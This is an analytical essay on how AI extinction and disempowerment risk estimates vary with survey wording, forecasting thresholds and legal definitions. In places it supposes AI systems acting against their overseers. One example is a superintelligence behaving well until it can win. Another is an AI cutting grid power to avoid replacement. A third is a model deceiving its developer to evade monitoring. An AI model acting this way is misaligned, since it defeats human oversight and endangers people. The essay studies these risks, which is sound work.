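Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, and naming loss of control probably gave the researchers a story to picture.

The hundred-year version produced a lower mean than the version with no deadline, as it should, but only by 1.8 points. Taken literally, this means almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. But people who saw no deadline may equally have been thinking of about a century, and a gap this small could also be due to chance.

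The "extremely bad" question produced the strangest result of the four. Almost the same people answered it and one of the other versions, yet their average was 9% on this question and about 16.6% on the other, when if anything it should have been higher on this one. Suppose a researcher thinks that extinction and disempowerment would both be extremely bad, and that only high-level machine intelligence could cause them. Assuming that such machines will exist can only raise this researcher's probability. Someone who sees a 16% chance of the catastrophe and an 80% chance that the machines will ever exist should answer at least 20%.

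The format may explain much of the drop. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the mean for every option: 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for "more or less neutral", 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad". People who have to fill five boxes tend to put something in each, which leaves less for the last one. Another possibility, which matters more here, is that some respondents think permanent disempowerment would be merely "on balance bad", or even good. The data don't show which explanation is right.

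Grace and colleagues read the results differently. They point out that the medians are close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or something similar. Similar medians are weak evidence for this, because two questions can both have a median of 5% even when people have quite different futures in mind. These two questions also have very different means.

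Wording had a far bigger effect on the survey's questions about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, though the achievement sounds nearly the same. The survey asked some people for the year in which a given probability would be reached and others for the probability for a given year. This difference alone moved the 50% point for tasks from 17 years away to 34.

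Compared with that, the answers about catastrophe held up well. They support AI Impacts' modest claim that the typical respondent gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction, but not fine distinctions between 5% and 10%.

A respondent who writes "5%" may just mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Nobody seems to have tried this on AI researchers. AI Impacts replies that somebody who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave far more than 5%. This reply is persuasive about rounding, but less so about whether people have a stable number in mind before they're asked.

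### Why the answers can't be split

A researcher's answer, p, is the sum of two probabilities:

p = e + d,

where e is the chance that AI causes extinction and d is the chance that people survive but suffer permanent and severe disempowerment. An answer of 5% could mean that e is 5% and d is zero. It could also mean that e is 0.1% and d is 4.9%. The same goes for the averages. A mean of 16.2% is compatible with any mean for extinction from zero to 16.2%.

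Grace and her colleagues changed the cause and the date across the three versions but never the outcome, so comparing the versions doesn't help. To find e, they would need to ask a random group about extinction alone. Some forecasters have been asked that, with a numerical threshold for survivors, but they were different people answering in a different setting.

AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations, and thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about outcomes other than extinction. Grace adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. People may picture a plague when they think of extinction, but governments and companies handing over decisions one by one when they think of disempowerment.

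This distinction is often lost when others cite the survey's figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on one claim, that there was a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. Grey and Segerie carefully separate the possible outcomes elsewhere, but they give the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure properly in one sentence, including both the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and the condition that AI can outperform humans on all tasks.

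### Does the survey presuppose doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects, and that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see funding for careful analysis of each risk than a poll on how much to worry.

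Dietterich is right that the "extremely bad" question contains this assumption. But the three questions about extinction and disempowerment don't, and they produced higher means, so the assumption can't explain the headline figures. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss. Asking people for the probability of human extinction suggests that the possibility is worth estimating, and some people who would never have raised the subject will give a number.

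AI Impacts has several replies. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced that figure.

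These replies deal with people who began answering. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering any questions. If all of them had answered and put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, the share giving it at least 5% would have dropped from 58% to 49%, and the median would have fallen below 5%. This worst case is unlikely. AI Impacts notes that these people could have seen no more than the first three pages, and that only the third mentions extinction. The 85% who never responded are a much larger unknown. Grace and her colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that women and people in industry were less likely to take part, but the comparison couldn't show what non-respondents think about AI risk.

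Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She suspected that other busy senior people would too, and objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average, but this made little difference to the results. Of that group, 59% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Leaving out the ethics conferences might matter more, but the survey has no answers from their researchers to check this.

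Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. That is a fair criticism, but more detail might not lower the estimates. When Grace and her colleagues named even a general cause, the estimates were higher.

Grace defends the question by saying that people want to know whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that at least one survey should include it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that the public has often heard that nobody who works in AI is worried. Even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove this.

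### Asking what worries them instead

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a survey from University College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts with privileged access to the future, and for leaving them no room to frame the risks themselves. In June and July 2024 they surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

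The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and one of their examples is a worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. Some researchers in that category may well have been thinking of a permanent loss of control. Even if we add the two categories, the total is at most about 7%, so nearly all of these researchers worry most about something else.

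This result is compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can think AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. The AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern when it asked about concern instead of probability. Grace and colleagues report that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure among eleven scenarios. A scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce the role of humans in decisions ranked near the bottom for extreme concern.

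A 5% chance of extinction equals 400 million deaths in expectation, which would seem to warrant more concern than misinformation. Some respondents who put misinformation first may not quite believe their own estimates. But those estimates also include disempowerment, and a person who regards that as distant or tolerable has less reason to worry.

Each team has reason to doubt the other's sample. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4%, counting only the responses O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. The O'Donovan survey also included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it, so the two surveys sampled slightly different groups.

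### Two groups that gave higher estimates

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers were leaders and prominent thinkers in work on existential risk and AI safety. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

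Respondents read the same question, but their comments show different views of what disempowerment means and whether it would be bad. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like us were around. A third took the word to mean that humanity had lost control and almost none of its values survived, which excludes deliberately handing control to a successor species that shares many of them. Another asked how much control most of us have over our own time even now.

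Such readings can greatly change an answer. Two people with identical forecasts might both see a 5% chance of extinction and a separate 30% chance that humanity permanently hands power to AI systems that share its values. If only one of them counts the handover as disempowerment, that person would answer 35% and the other 5%.

A month later, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a talk about a book Soares had written with Yudkowsky. They used the any-cause question from AI Impacts, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges to choose from instead of a blank space (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

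| | AI Impacts, 2023 | Summit, 2026 | Harvard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,321 AI researchers | 59 leaders in existential-risk work | 89 people at a book talk |
| Cause | Advances in AI | Any | Advances in AI |
| Disempowerment must be | Permanent and severe | Permanent | Permanent and severe |
| Deadline | None | 2100 | None |
| Condition | None | None | Companies proceed largely unimpeded |
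| Median | 5% | 25% | 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |
| Mean | 16% | 34% | 51% before, 57% after |

The bottom three rows don't measure the same thing. The summit question covers every cause, including a nuclear war unrelated to AI, which should raise the answers, but its deadline should lower them. The Harvard question is conditional, so its answers leave out any chance people see of governments stepping in. The answer ranges may also have affected the results. The middle option was 40–60%, labeled "roughly a coin flip", and anyone below 5% had to choose "very unlikely or impossible". People often treat the middle of a scale as the normal answer, and the researchers in 2023 had no scale.

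Selection probably matters more than any of this. People rarely become leaders in preventing existential catastrophe if they think one very unlikely. The summit's organisers acknowledged this, and one critic complained that they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos that argued for those ideas, and then reported that they agreed. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When AI Impacts varied the wording within the same population, the means for the three extinction questions stayed within five points of each other. Compared with the mean for researchers who answered the any-cause version, the summit's mean was 18 points higher and the Harvard audience's, before the talk, was 34 points higher. That suggests selection explains most of the difference, though nobody has tried the Harvard condition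 or the Harvard ranges on a random group of researchers. Kestin and Soares give the self-selected audience and two years of progress in AI as likely reasons for the gap, but can't say how much each contributed.

The comparison of the same people before and after the talk is much more reliable. The mean rose by six points, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The median moved from one range to the next, which makes the shift look bigger than it was. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. The paper acknowledges that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

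Kauk put the any-cause question, word for word, to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, twice that of the human researchers, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The comparison may not be fair, because the prompt also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, with examples such as AI systems that seek power or only appear to be under control. The researchers who answered the any-cause version in 2023 had no such list with the question. The models may also have learned the published results in training, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts.

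## Forecasting panels and laws that count deaths and damage

If someone gives "permanent and severe disempowerment" a 5% chance, people could still argue afterwards about whether it had happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert predictions are often too vague to check. His remedy, which Tim Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*, is to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting doesn't help when the prediction is that everybody dies. But a forecaster can at least replace "doom" with an event others could check, such as the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

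Lawmakers need numbers to make a law enforceable. A court can establish that 51 people died or that a cyberattack cost more than a billion dollars, but neither a court nor a company could tell whether the company had obeyed a duty to protect humanity's potential.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock works with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures.

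Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the two outcomes it used. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that the human population falls below 5,000. Despite its name, the tournament had no question about existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. At the extinction threshold, about one person in 1.6 million would still be alive, but nobody would have to confirm that every human had died to settle the question.

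The median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, at 12% by 2100. The same group's median for extinction, meaning the death of nearly everyone, was 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. Catastrophe was thus four times as likely as extinction in the experts' forecasts and more than five times as likely in the superforecasters'. For 2030, the superforecasters gave 0.01% for catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction, which made catastrophe 100 times as likely.

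The choice of threshold can change which risk ranks highest. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. They gave nuclear weapons only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A nuclear war could kill a great many people quickly, but no one would have a reason to track down the survivors. Some forecasters doubted that an AI would do so either. They argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching the millions of people who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might use up resources people need, or make the planet uninhabitable for reasons of its own, so it would not need to track people down.

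The institute could not pay forecasters for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer they came. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, just five people, gave 3% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, far below the other experts. This might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but predicting other forecasters is a different skill from predicting AI. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

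Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither of the two groups materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Karger told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the results for extinction from all causes (6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters) seem very big. He cautioned that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of this sort.

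A central disagreement in the tournament was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to do the damage. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This should count against the superforecasters' low figures to the extent that they assumed slow progress, but it isn't evidence about whether the AI would kill anyone once it arrived.

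Superforecasters gave a higher estimate in a follow-up survey, but much of the increase could be due to the question's wording. Asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The same people had earlier given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, so Hadshar reports that their estimate more than quadrupled. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, was about "human extinction" and didn't specify AI as the cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from *any* cause at 1%.

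### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

Its lowest threshold was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance of this at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters, who had been the least worried about extinction in 2022, thought a serious AI accident or attack was more likely than the other groups did. These views are compatible because an event can meet this threshold without causing extinction.

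Experts and superforecasters both think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. The causes they mentioned most were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

The panel kept 10% as the threshold for a global catastrophe, measured as the share of people alive at the start of a five-year period who die by its end. The median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of this size a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel also made forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

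| Chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high, though both numbers are small. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as 10% of humanity, because some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules.

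With rapid progress, the panel's median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war might count as AI-related if an AI system gave bad advice during the crisis. Estimates of AI risk can therefore depend as much on how directly AI must cause the deaths as on how many deaths are required.

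The 5% from LEAP is lower than the 12% that the tournament's experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100, but the two groups are made up of different people, and the gap may reflect whom the institute recruited more than any change of mind. Only 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question. A commenter on Hadshar's article also noted that 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI.

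A precise forecasting question can be settled, but sometimes the answer depends on a detail that few people care about. For example, LEAP also asked whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

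### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. AIRO takes the median of the forecasts from four of the most capable models (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, project page, 2026).

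AIRO covers increasing levels of loss, which Harford says range from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. Below that top level, the models forecast the total harm from AI-related incidents, epidemics caused by people, cyber incidents and misalignment, rather than whether any single event is big enough. Economic damage or illness can also count in place of deaths, so one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

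On 10 September the models put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Over the same periods, they gave 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19% for a catastrophe from any cause. Individual models differed a good deal, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. Harford, writing soon after the launch, reported a figure below 5% for 2050, perhaps because the forecasts changed afterwards.

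AIRO also has the models estimate the risk if AI advances faster than they forecast. Each model had given AI only a 25% chance of beating a certain capability score by March 2027. On the assumption that AI would reach that score, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

These forecasts deserve more attention than they would have a year earlier. The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but says researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds. The benchmark can't test forecasts for 2100. All four models come from two companies, and any of them might find the institute's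 human forecasts while searching the web, so their agreement with people, or with each other, is weaker evidence than it looks.

Even careful forecasters can mistake what an estimate refers to. The institute's announcement of AIRO cites Amodei's 25% estimate as a chance of human extinction, but he gave it as the chance of things going "really, really badly".

### How the probability falls as the threshold rises

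The tournament, the panel and AIRO had different dates and participants, but they used similar enough methods to be compared.

| Threshold for an event caused by AI | Whose median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | – | 70% | – |
| | LEAP experts, 2026 | – | 62% | – |
| | LEAP public, 2026 | – | 35% | – |
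| 10% of humanity dies | AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| | Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A threshold that either deaths or damage can meet is only as strict as the easier of the two. The amount of damage equated with one death varies widely. In LEAP's question, $100 billion in damage is equivalent to 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. AIRO's example works out to $2.2 million per death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes another expert study that defined a "catastrophic outcome" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm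 on the scale of a civilisation. Its figures work out to $100,000 per death.

Experts in that study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for the risk that AI systems possess dangerous capabilities, if companies and organisations stay on their current course. A very costly cyberattack that killed nobody could count as catastrophic, and so could serious damage to public trust, if the expert thought it serious enough. These figures therefore don't show that the experts are much more pessimistic than LEAP's, who gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2030. The study doesn't include its experts' estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

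### Can small disasters warn us about large ones?

Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn from them about larger risks. Insurers have seen many small floods and earthquakes, and can use them to estimate how quickly the frequency falls as the size grows.

We can try it with LEAP's figures for 2050, treating the lowest threshold as 50 deaths and ignoring the damage. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, which is 16 million times as many, or about 7.2 steps of ten. The experts' probability falls from 62% to 2% over those steps, a factor of 31. If every step reduced it equally, each would divide it by

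31^(1/7.2) ≈ 1.6.

Extinction is one more step of ten, so its probability by 2050 would be 2% divided by 1.6, or about 1.2%.

The tournament's forecasters thought this last step was different from the others. For 2050, the experts' probability of extinction was less than a quarter of their probability of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about one twenty-fourth. There are good reasons to expect a break in the line. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity may be less than a tenth of the way to killing everyone, because the disease may be unable to reach the survivors. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone or nobody, with no medium-sized disasters first, because if it expected to lose an early fight, it would have a reason to behave well until it could win.

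Small disasters may even make large ones less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules. If so, a decade of accidents could be followed by a safer century, and a lack of accidents might not be a good sign.

The cause of a disaster matters more than its death toll as evidence about AI takeover. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid causes a blackout by mistake, and another cuts the power deliberately to stop its operators from replacing it. If 60 people die in each case, both pass LEAP's lowest threshold. The mistake is a reason to test software better, while the sabotage would be evidence for the mechanism described by people who warn of a takeover. The sabotage would be just as informative if the hospital generators worked and nobody died, but then it would count only if the damage was very expensive.

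### Losing control without a death

A permanent AI takeover in which everyone lives could fail to count as a catastrophe under any of these questions. The population would not fall by 10%, let alone below 5,000. If the economy grew under AI management, there might be no damage to count either. Forecasters who had predicted "no catastrophe" would be scored as correct, even though humanity could have lost, in Greaves's terms, nearly all the expected value of its future.

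The institute knows about this gap. When a reader asked why the tournament hadn't covered existential risk more broadly, one of its staff guessed that the organisers had chosen catastrophe and extinction because they were easier to define in a checkable way. The institute then tried to address the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, which was both a debate and a study of why the disagreement persists. The "concerned" group's median forecast for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

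The organisers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but couldn't find a satisfactory test for "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. They settled on extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stayed below one million. This gives "permanent" an exact meaning, though it would take a million years to confirm that a collapse met the definition.

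It also leaves out most of the outcomes that some people worry about. One reader objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from an AI takeover, because a typical takeover would make the economy grow enormously and leave some people alive. In one of his examples, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and gradually acquire nearly all power and resources without killing anyone. He suggested testing for control by asking whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The institute's staff thought this was a helpful direction. But the test depends on what AI systems could do, and people would have to agree on the answer while everything still looked normal.

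Changing the outcome raised the sceptics' forecasts proportionally more than the concerned group's. When the project asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the sceptics' median rose about eightfold, from 0.12% to 1%, and the concerned group's rose from 20% to 32%. The concerned group's median was still more than 30 times the sceptics', so different definitions could not fully explain the disagreement.

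The organisers also asked when AI would "displace" humans as the main force deciding what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The organisers admitted that the question was highly imperfect, since a happy future in which people choose to follow AI systems' advice also counted as displacement.

Newer projects forecast more than deaths and damage. AIRO's models forecast the probability of human disempowerment through AI as well as deaths. LEAP asked experts about democracy. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three do. Anyone could check the published index for this loss of political control, but it would be much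 smaller than permanent disempowerment because the new rulers would be human and might fall within a generation.

Thresholds for single events also miss harm spread across many small incidents. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. Over a few years, the extra losses could pass $100 billion without any single fraud or break-in causing close to that much damage.

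### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

Legislators have set far lower thresholds than the tournament did. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

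The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths and damage, the weapons, the crimes and the evasion as four alternatives, which makes the definition look wider than it is. A model that escapes its developer's control meets the definition only if the escape could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

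Legislators also considered a higher threshold. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis of the bill gave it as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. No fact about AI makes either number the correct one, but a law can use any reasonable threshold as long as companies know what it is.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that both now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. One possible difference is that New York's definition refers to catastrophic risk itself, which makes it circular. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law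 firm Wiley, a model's evasion of control counts in New York if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

An event that killed 51 people would be about 160 million times smaller than human extinction and 16 million times smaller than the global catastrophe in LEAP's question. The threshold can still be reasonable, because the laws mainly require developers to assess such risks, publish how they manage them and report incidents, and this work has to begin before an extinction. Anything that could kill everyone by one of the listed routes could also kill 51 people, so a company that looks honestly for the smaller danger should also find the larger one.

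The New York definition excludes some deaths that forecasters count. According to Wiley's account, it excludes information that is already public, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. If a military AI system killed 60 people in a lawful federal operation, LEAP could count it as a major harm event, but it would not be a catastrophic risk under the New York definition. LEAP's forecasters named military systems among the more likely sources of major harm events.

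A takeover in which nobody was hurt would probably meet the definition only if it caused enough financial loss. For example, a model that escaped and stole more than a billion dollars would qualify, but one that people willingly put in charge of their businesses, one decision at a time, would not.

The reporting rules go a little further, requiring developers to report any "critical safety incident". In New York, this includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk, but it need not cause any deaths. One honest report of such deception would be a better warning of a takeover than a long list of fatal software errors. If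 an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### Loss of control in Europe, extinction in Washington

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering the outcome left out of death counts. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks must always consider four such risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or cost of damage.

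A peaceful takeover clearly falls within the code, but much smaller events might too. The definition doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent or to involve more than one model. The Act narrows the definition somewhat by requiring a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the European market. Within that limit, loss of control could mean anything from a rogue model that engineers take a week to shut down to the end of human power over the future. How far a case is from permanent disempowerment depends on how many people it affects, how much control they lose and how hard it would be to get back.

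Only the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill, puts extinction into law. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation across the world. Bostrom and Ord would both call a permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI an existential risk, but under the Act it could at most be a global catastrophic risk.

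| Law or code | Term | What has to be at stake | Distance from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | About 160 million times fewer deaths |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | The same |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No death count; anything from one rogue model to a permanent takeover |
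| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Existential risk | Human extinction | None |

Congress could be so strict because the Act gives its duties to the government. It requires officials to assess the worst risks and plan for them, but it doesn't require companies to prevent them. California's legislators were writing rules for companies, which need to know what to look for and report before a catastrophe kills everyone.

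## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": the claim that takeover means extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "extinction" as strictly as Congress did, and they think extinction is the likely result of what AI companies are now trying to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that this is not hyperbole. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked what the title meant, Soares said the most likely outcome was "literally everybody on the planet dying".

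The claim is that superintelligence will kill everyone if anyone builds it, with no date given for when this would happen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in his review of the book that superintelligence won't kill anybody if AI progress tapers off before anyone builds it.

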